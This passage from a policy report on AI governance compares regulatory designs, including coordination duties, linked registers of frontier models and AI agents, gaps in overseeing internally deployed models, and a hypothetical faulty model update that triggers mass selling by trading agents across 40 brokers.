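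The 1974 split separated promoting an industry from policing it, whereas the AI proposal would separate two kinds of policing. The split is more relevant to bodies like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models from inside a department that promotes American business. The stuck valve more closely resembles a fault in a shared model. The NRC was the only safety regulator for both plants, but that was not enough to get the warning from the first plant to the second.

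### Tools for coordination

In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) warn against confusing two separate choices, whether agencies' powers overlap and whether the agencies coordinate. Lawmakers could give two AI regulators entirely separate powers and still require them to share what they find.

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) catalogues the tools American agencies use when each is responsible for part of a problem. Freeman and Rossi doubt that mergers help much, because merging the federal financial regulators, for example, would move the coordination problem inside one agency. As a White House adviser, Freeman had worked on some of the efforts they describe, so she was not a neutral judge of their success.

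A duty to consult is the simplest tool, and its strength depends on what an agency must do with the advice it receives. At the weak end, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" others before it registers a pesticide. When it writes pesticide rules, it must publish any comments the agriculture department sends within 30 days, along with its own reply. When the federal energy regulator licenses a hydropower dam, it must adopt other federal agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law. At the strong end, the Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal-mining waste without the EPA's consent.

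A frontier regulator could work under the hydropower rule. If the financial supervisor recommended releasing a new model to banks two weeks after everyone else, the frontier regulator would have to agree or publish its legal reasons for refusing. Consultation takes time, and it achieves little if it comes late. Freeman and Rossi note that the agency that approved offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had apparently made its decisions before the government's ocean scientists raised their concerns.

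Agencies often prefer a memorandum because it is quick to write and easy to change, but courts generally will not enforce it. In 2006 nine federal agencies signed a memorandum that made the Department of Energy the lead authority for power lines across federal land. Companies still had to apply to one agency after another. A new agreement in 2009 gave the lead to the departments that managed most of the land, set deadlines and required a single record. The comparison suggests that a lead authority needs power over the matter in dispute as well as the title of lead.

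A joint council can look at risks that cross agencies' boundaries. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has that job in the United States and can also mediate disputes. But Freeman and Rossi cite a review in which Congress's auditors found that seven of nine financial regulators carrying out the 2010 law that created the council had no written policy for coordinating their rules. Shared responsibility also lets each agency blame the others. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that laws requiring agencies to coordinate can make it less clear who in the executive branch is accountable.

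Lawmakers also have to decide whether one regulator can act alone. Suppose the two judge independently, and each would order a stop in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they stop 81% of the dangerous cases and 0.25% of the harmless ones. If either can act, they stop 99% of the dangerous cases but nearly 10% of the harmless ones. A sensible compromise would let either regulator order a short pause and require both to agree to a long one. Giving each a permanent veto over stop orders would help companies play them off against each other, since a developer would need to persuade only the more sympathetic regulator.

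Shared evaluators would ease the shortage of specialists. The EPA and the federal road-safety agency similarly formed joint technical teams and pooled their data for a joint rule on cars. The road-safety agency used the EPA's research to improve its cost model, but each agency kept its own model. But an error in a shared AI laboratory's tests would mislead both regulators. Assigning a few of the laboratory's staff to challenge the others' results would reduce that risk.

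Firms could use one form to report an incident to both regulators, with the same model identifier in each copy. This would save firms work and help regulators link a developer's fault to a bank's loss. Firms should send a short first notice by the earlier of the two regulators' deadlines and could provide details later. The law would also have to limit who sees the report, because developers may fear that trade secrets will leak. A 2005 agreement between the US energy and futures regulators limited access to trading data by setting out how the energy regulator could request the data and who could receive it.

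Lawmakers could make one regulator's finding trigger a duty for the other, since sharing a report does not oblige anyone to act on it. For example, if three supervised firms reported the same fault, the frontier regulator might have to test the model within five days. If it confirmed a dangerous fault, the financial supervisor might have 24 hours to contact the affected firms and explain its response in writing. Such a duty makes warnings harder to ignore, but it can waste specialists' time on false alarms. It may also tempt officials to describe a finding vaguely so that nobody has to respond.

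### Linking two registers

Most of these tools work only if regulators can find out which firms use a faulty model. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes separate registers of frontier models and AI agents that could provide this information, although she does not propose linking them.

Developers would register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. For each model, they would disclose the training compute, the training data, the number of parameters, the tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. Registration would not require a model to pass a test. Only the government would see the disclosures, which are meant to show officials what models exist before they decide what to regulate.

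The purpose of the agent register would instead be to show whom to sue if an agent signs a contract and disappears. Each agent would have a public, lasting identity, which in most versions would be linked to a responsible person or company. Company registers do the same for businesses.

Buyers would help enforce both registers. A company that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty, much as an employer does for failing to check that a worker may legally work in the country. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration too. The government could then use suspension as an "off-switch", because law-abiding customers would stop using a suspended model or agent. Hadfield suggests that software might have to check a model's registration status every time a customer sends the model a request.

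Adding one field to each agent's entry would link the registers. The field would give the exact version of the model the agent runs on, using the same identifier as the model register. If the frontier regulator found a fault in version 4.2 of a model, a search might show that 312 agents at 40 brokers and 11 banks run on it, and name each firm's supervisor. If the entries also gave the most money each agent could commit, officials could estimate the size of the common exposure before anyone had lost money. They could get the same information by asking 51 firms, but that would take longer because some firms would first have to ask their suppliers.

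The government would have to keep the link confidential, because criminals could otherwise use the public agent register to see which firms shared a weakness. The combined database would still be an attractive target. It would also go out of date quickly unless developers updated the version field automatically.

The off-switch also needs to be used with care, because suspending a model's registration would stop all 312 agents at once, with the same drawback as a market-wide kill switch. A regulator could instead suspend the model for one kind of task, such as placing orders, if the register recorded what each agent does. Models that anyone can download are harder to cover, since their developers can't see who runs a copy. Hadfield assumed that these models were too small to count as frontier models, but the best of them may now be only months behind the frontier.

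### Companies on both sides of the line

The division between developers and deployers is less clear when one company is both. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines advanced AI systems that developers use only within their own organisations, for example to write code or run experiments. These systems may have fewer safeguards than public products and more access to company data and computers. Customers and outside researchers never see them, so regulators get little warning of a problem.

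Kwon and Casper compared the law in the EU, California and New York, and a proposed federal law, as of January 2026. They found three recurring gaps: coverage of internal use is unclear, checks assume a stable product, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. On one reading, it also covers most models that developers use internally for everyday work, because connecting a model to tools and company data makes it part of a system. The exemption for scientific research is narrow. So a model that writes a developer's code every day is probably covered, but the prototype in the Hugging Face test probably was not. Developers of a covered model must provide the detailed safety report only when they place the model on the market. Until then, the AI Office mainly sees a general description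 of the developer's procedures.

California and New York deal with internal use more directly. Both require quarterly summaries of internal risks, and a review of those risks before a large developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively" or requires the test data behind the summaries. New York will also require large developers to register every two years, but the registration will not identify their internal models. The proposed federal law would define deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to internal use.

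Gradual change is a problem under all of these laws. A developer may adjust an internal model daily and decide that no single adjustment is important enough to report. If each adjustment improves the model's hacking ability by 0.5%, 60 adjustments improve it by about 35%. A reporting rule would have to apply to the total change since the last assessment, just as a limit on an agent's payments has to apply to the running total.

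Kwon and Casper describe possible remedies without choosing between them. Duties could begin when an internal system does work the company relies on, can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These tests fit the risk well, but outsiders cannot easily check whether a system meets them. A limit on the total computation used to run the model is easier to verify, though it may not match the risk.

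A developer's internal use of a model can create market risk as well as frontier risk. Suppose a developer lets an unreleased agent invest $5 billion of the company's own cash. The state laws cover catastrophic risks, so the developer's quarterly summary need not mention trading losses. The company has no clients and may not need authorisation as a financial firm. Its broker would still have to apply order limits, but might not know that an untested model was making the decisions. By contrast, a bank that trained a frontier-scale model for its own use would face two regulators asking for much of the same evidence.

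Lawmakers could cover both companies by basing duties on activities instead of types of company. Anyone who trains a frontier model, even for internal use, would file a model entry. Anyone whose agents commit more than a set amount in financial markets would file an agent entry and accept trading limits. The developer would answer to the financial supervisor for the $5 billion, and the bank would answer to the frontier regulator for the model. Both regulators would use the same incident report.

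### One faulty update at 40 brokers

Regulators would have much less time in a market emergency than they had in the TSB case. Suppose 25 American, nine British and six EU brokers use agents built on the same model. At 10:30 in New York, while European markets are still open, the developer installs an update meant to make the model follow instructions more closely. The new version treats "protect the client from losses" as an order to sell any share that falls by 1%. Each sale lowers prices and causes more sales. Each broker's agents sell $4 million a minute more than they should, for a total of $160 million a minute across all 40 brokers.

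The exchange is probably the first to notice a pattern, though it cannot see the cause. The developer knows who received the update but cannot see the trades. A broker sees only its own trades, and an extra $4 million of sales a minute may be within its limits. If the exchange raises the alarm after ten minutes, the agents will already have made $1.6 billion of unwanted sales.

Officials then have to connect the sales to the update. If they need an hour to question 40 brokers and their software suppliers, the agents could sell another $9.6 billion. With linked registers, officials might find the common model in five minutes, after another $0.8 billion of sales. These times are invented, but they illustrate how linked registers could matter more than the number of regulators. A single regulator would have an advantage only if its market staff could search its frontier staff's records, and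 the NRC's experience shows that people in the same agency can fail to pass on a warning.

Two regulators with a duty to consult could lose time at this stage, because the duty in section 3D begins when a regulator proposes to use a power, and neither yet knows enough to propose anything. A lead authority would have a clear duty to start the inquiry and call the developer.

Under all three designs, market officials should have the power to halt trading. The American market-wide circuit breaker might not help, because prices could fall by 4%, which is short of the 7% that triggers it. Officials could suspend particular shares, but that would also stop investors who had nothing to do with the fault from trading them. Ordering the 40 brokers to disconnect their agents would be more precise.

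A single regulator could give that order at once. If two regulators had to consult for half an hour first, the agents would sell another $4.8 billion. The duty to consult would need an emergency exception that let the financial regulator act immediately and explain its decision later that day. A lead-authority arrangement would not need this exception if the law made the financial regulator the lead during trading hours.

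In Britain, the FCA also oversees trading venues. It would be the only financial regulator for most of the nine British brokers, and could disconnect their agents without asking the PRA. The FCA would normally have to consult the PRA before disconnecting the agents of a large investment firm that the PRA authorises, if the disconnection might harm the firm's soundness.

**Who may order the update reversed.** Disconnecting the agents stops the sales but leaves the faulty model in place. Reversing the update may be dangerous, though. Suppose the update also fixed a flaw that let criminals take control of agents, and 3,000 other customers, including hospitals, depend on that fix. Market officials would want the old version back, while frontier specialists might want to keep the new one.

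A single regulator would have both sets of facts and could decide quickly, but it might give more weight to the brokers' public losses than to an attack that had not yet happened. Under a duty to consult, the financial regulator could ask for a reversal, but the frontier regulator would decide and could refuse. If the financial regulator led and had full power over the developer, it could solve the brokers' problem in a way that left the hospitals exposed to attack.

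A narrower power would avoid that. The lead authority could make the developer return the 40 brokers to the old version for 24 hours, with their agents' access to outside messages switched off as a precaution. Only the frontier regulator could order a reversal for everyone. Developers would have to keep the previous version available and be able to serve different versions to different customers.

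**Who informs other countries.** The six EU brokers are together selling $24 million a minute, so a 30-minute delay in reaching their supervisors means another $720 million of sales. Securities regulators have agreements for exchanging information, but they wrote many of these for investigations, not for warnings within minutes. The frontier regulator would have its own contacts at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute.

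A single regulator could alert both groups. Two regulators with only a duty to consult each other might each assume that the other had sent the alert, or might send different accounts of the same event. A lead authority would send both groups one message giving the model's version, the time of the update and the step the brokers should take. The foreign authorities would then have to act under their own laws, and no British authority has a general power to make the developer reverse the update.

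### The EU, Britain and the United States compared

None of the three jurisdictions has linked registers or a lead authority for this kind of emergency. Their existing arrangements are as follows.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from developers | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | California receives summaries of internal risks, and New York will from January 2027; federal testing is largely voluntary |
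| Information between the two sides | National authorities report relevant findings on banks to the European Central Bank, but the AI Office may not use what it gathers with its new investigative powers outside the AI Act | The PRA and FCA must coordinate by law; the AI Security Institute cooperates by agreement | States may forward developers' reports to other agencies but need not |
| Power to stop a model | The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw it | No general power | No standing power to block a release; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
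| Power to stop trading or agents | National supervisors can suspend trading in a security, and trading firms must have a kill function | The FCA can suspend trading in a security and restrict a firm's business | Exchanges have circuit breakers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can suspend trading |
| Incident reports from developers | To the AI Office, with first reports due in 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | None required | Within 15 days in California, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
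| Incident reports from financial firms | To the financial supervisor, with a first notice of a major technology incident within 24 hours | To the firm's regulator, including significant AI failures and near misses | Banks report serious computer incidents to their federal supervisor within 36 hours |
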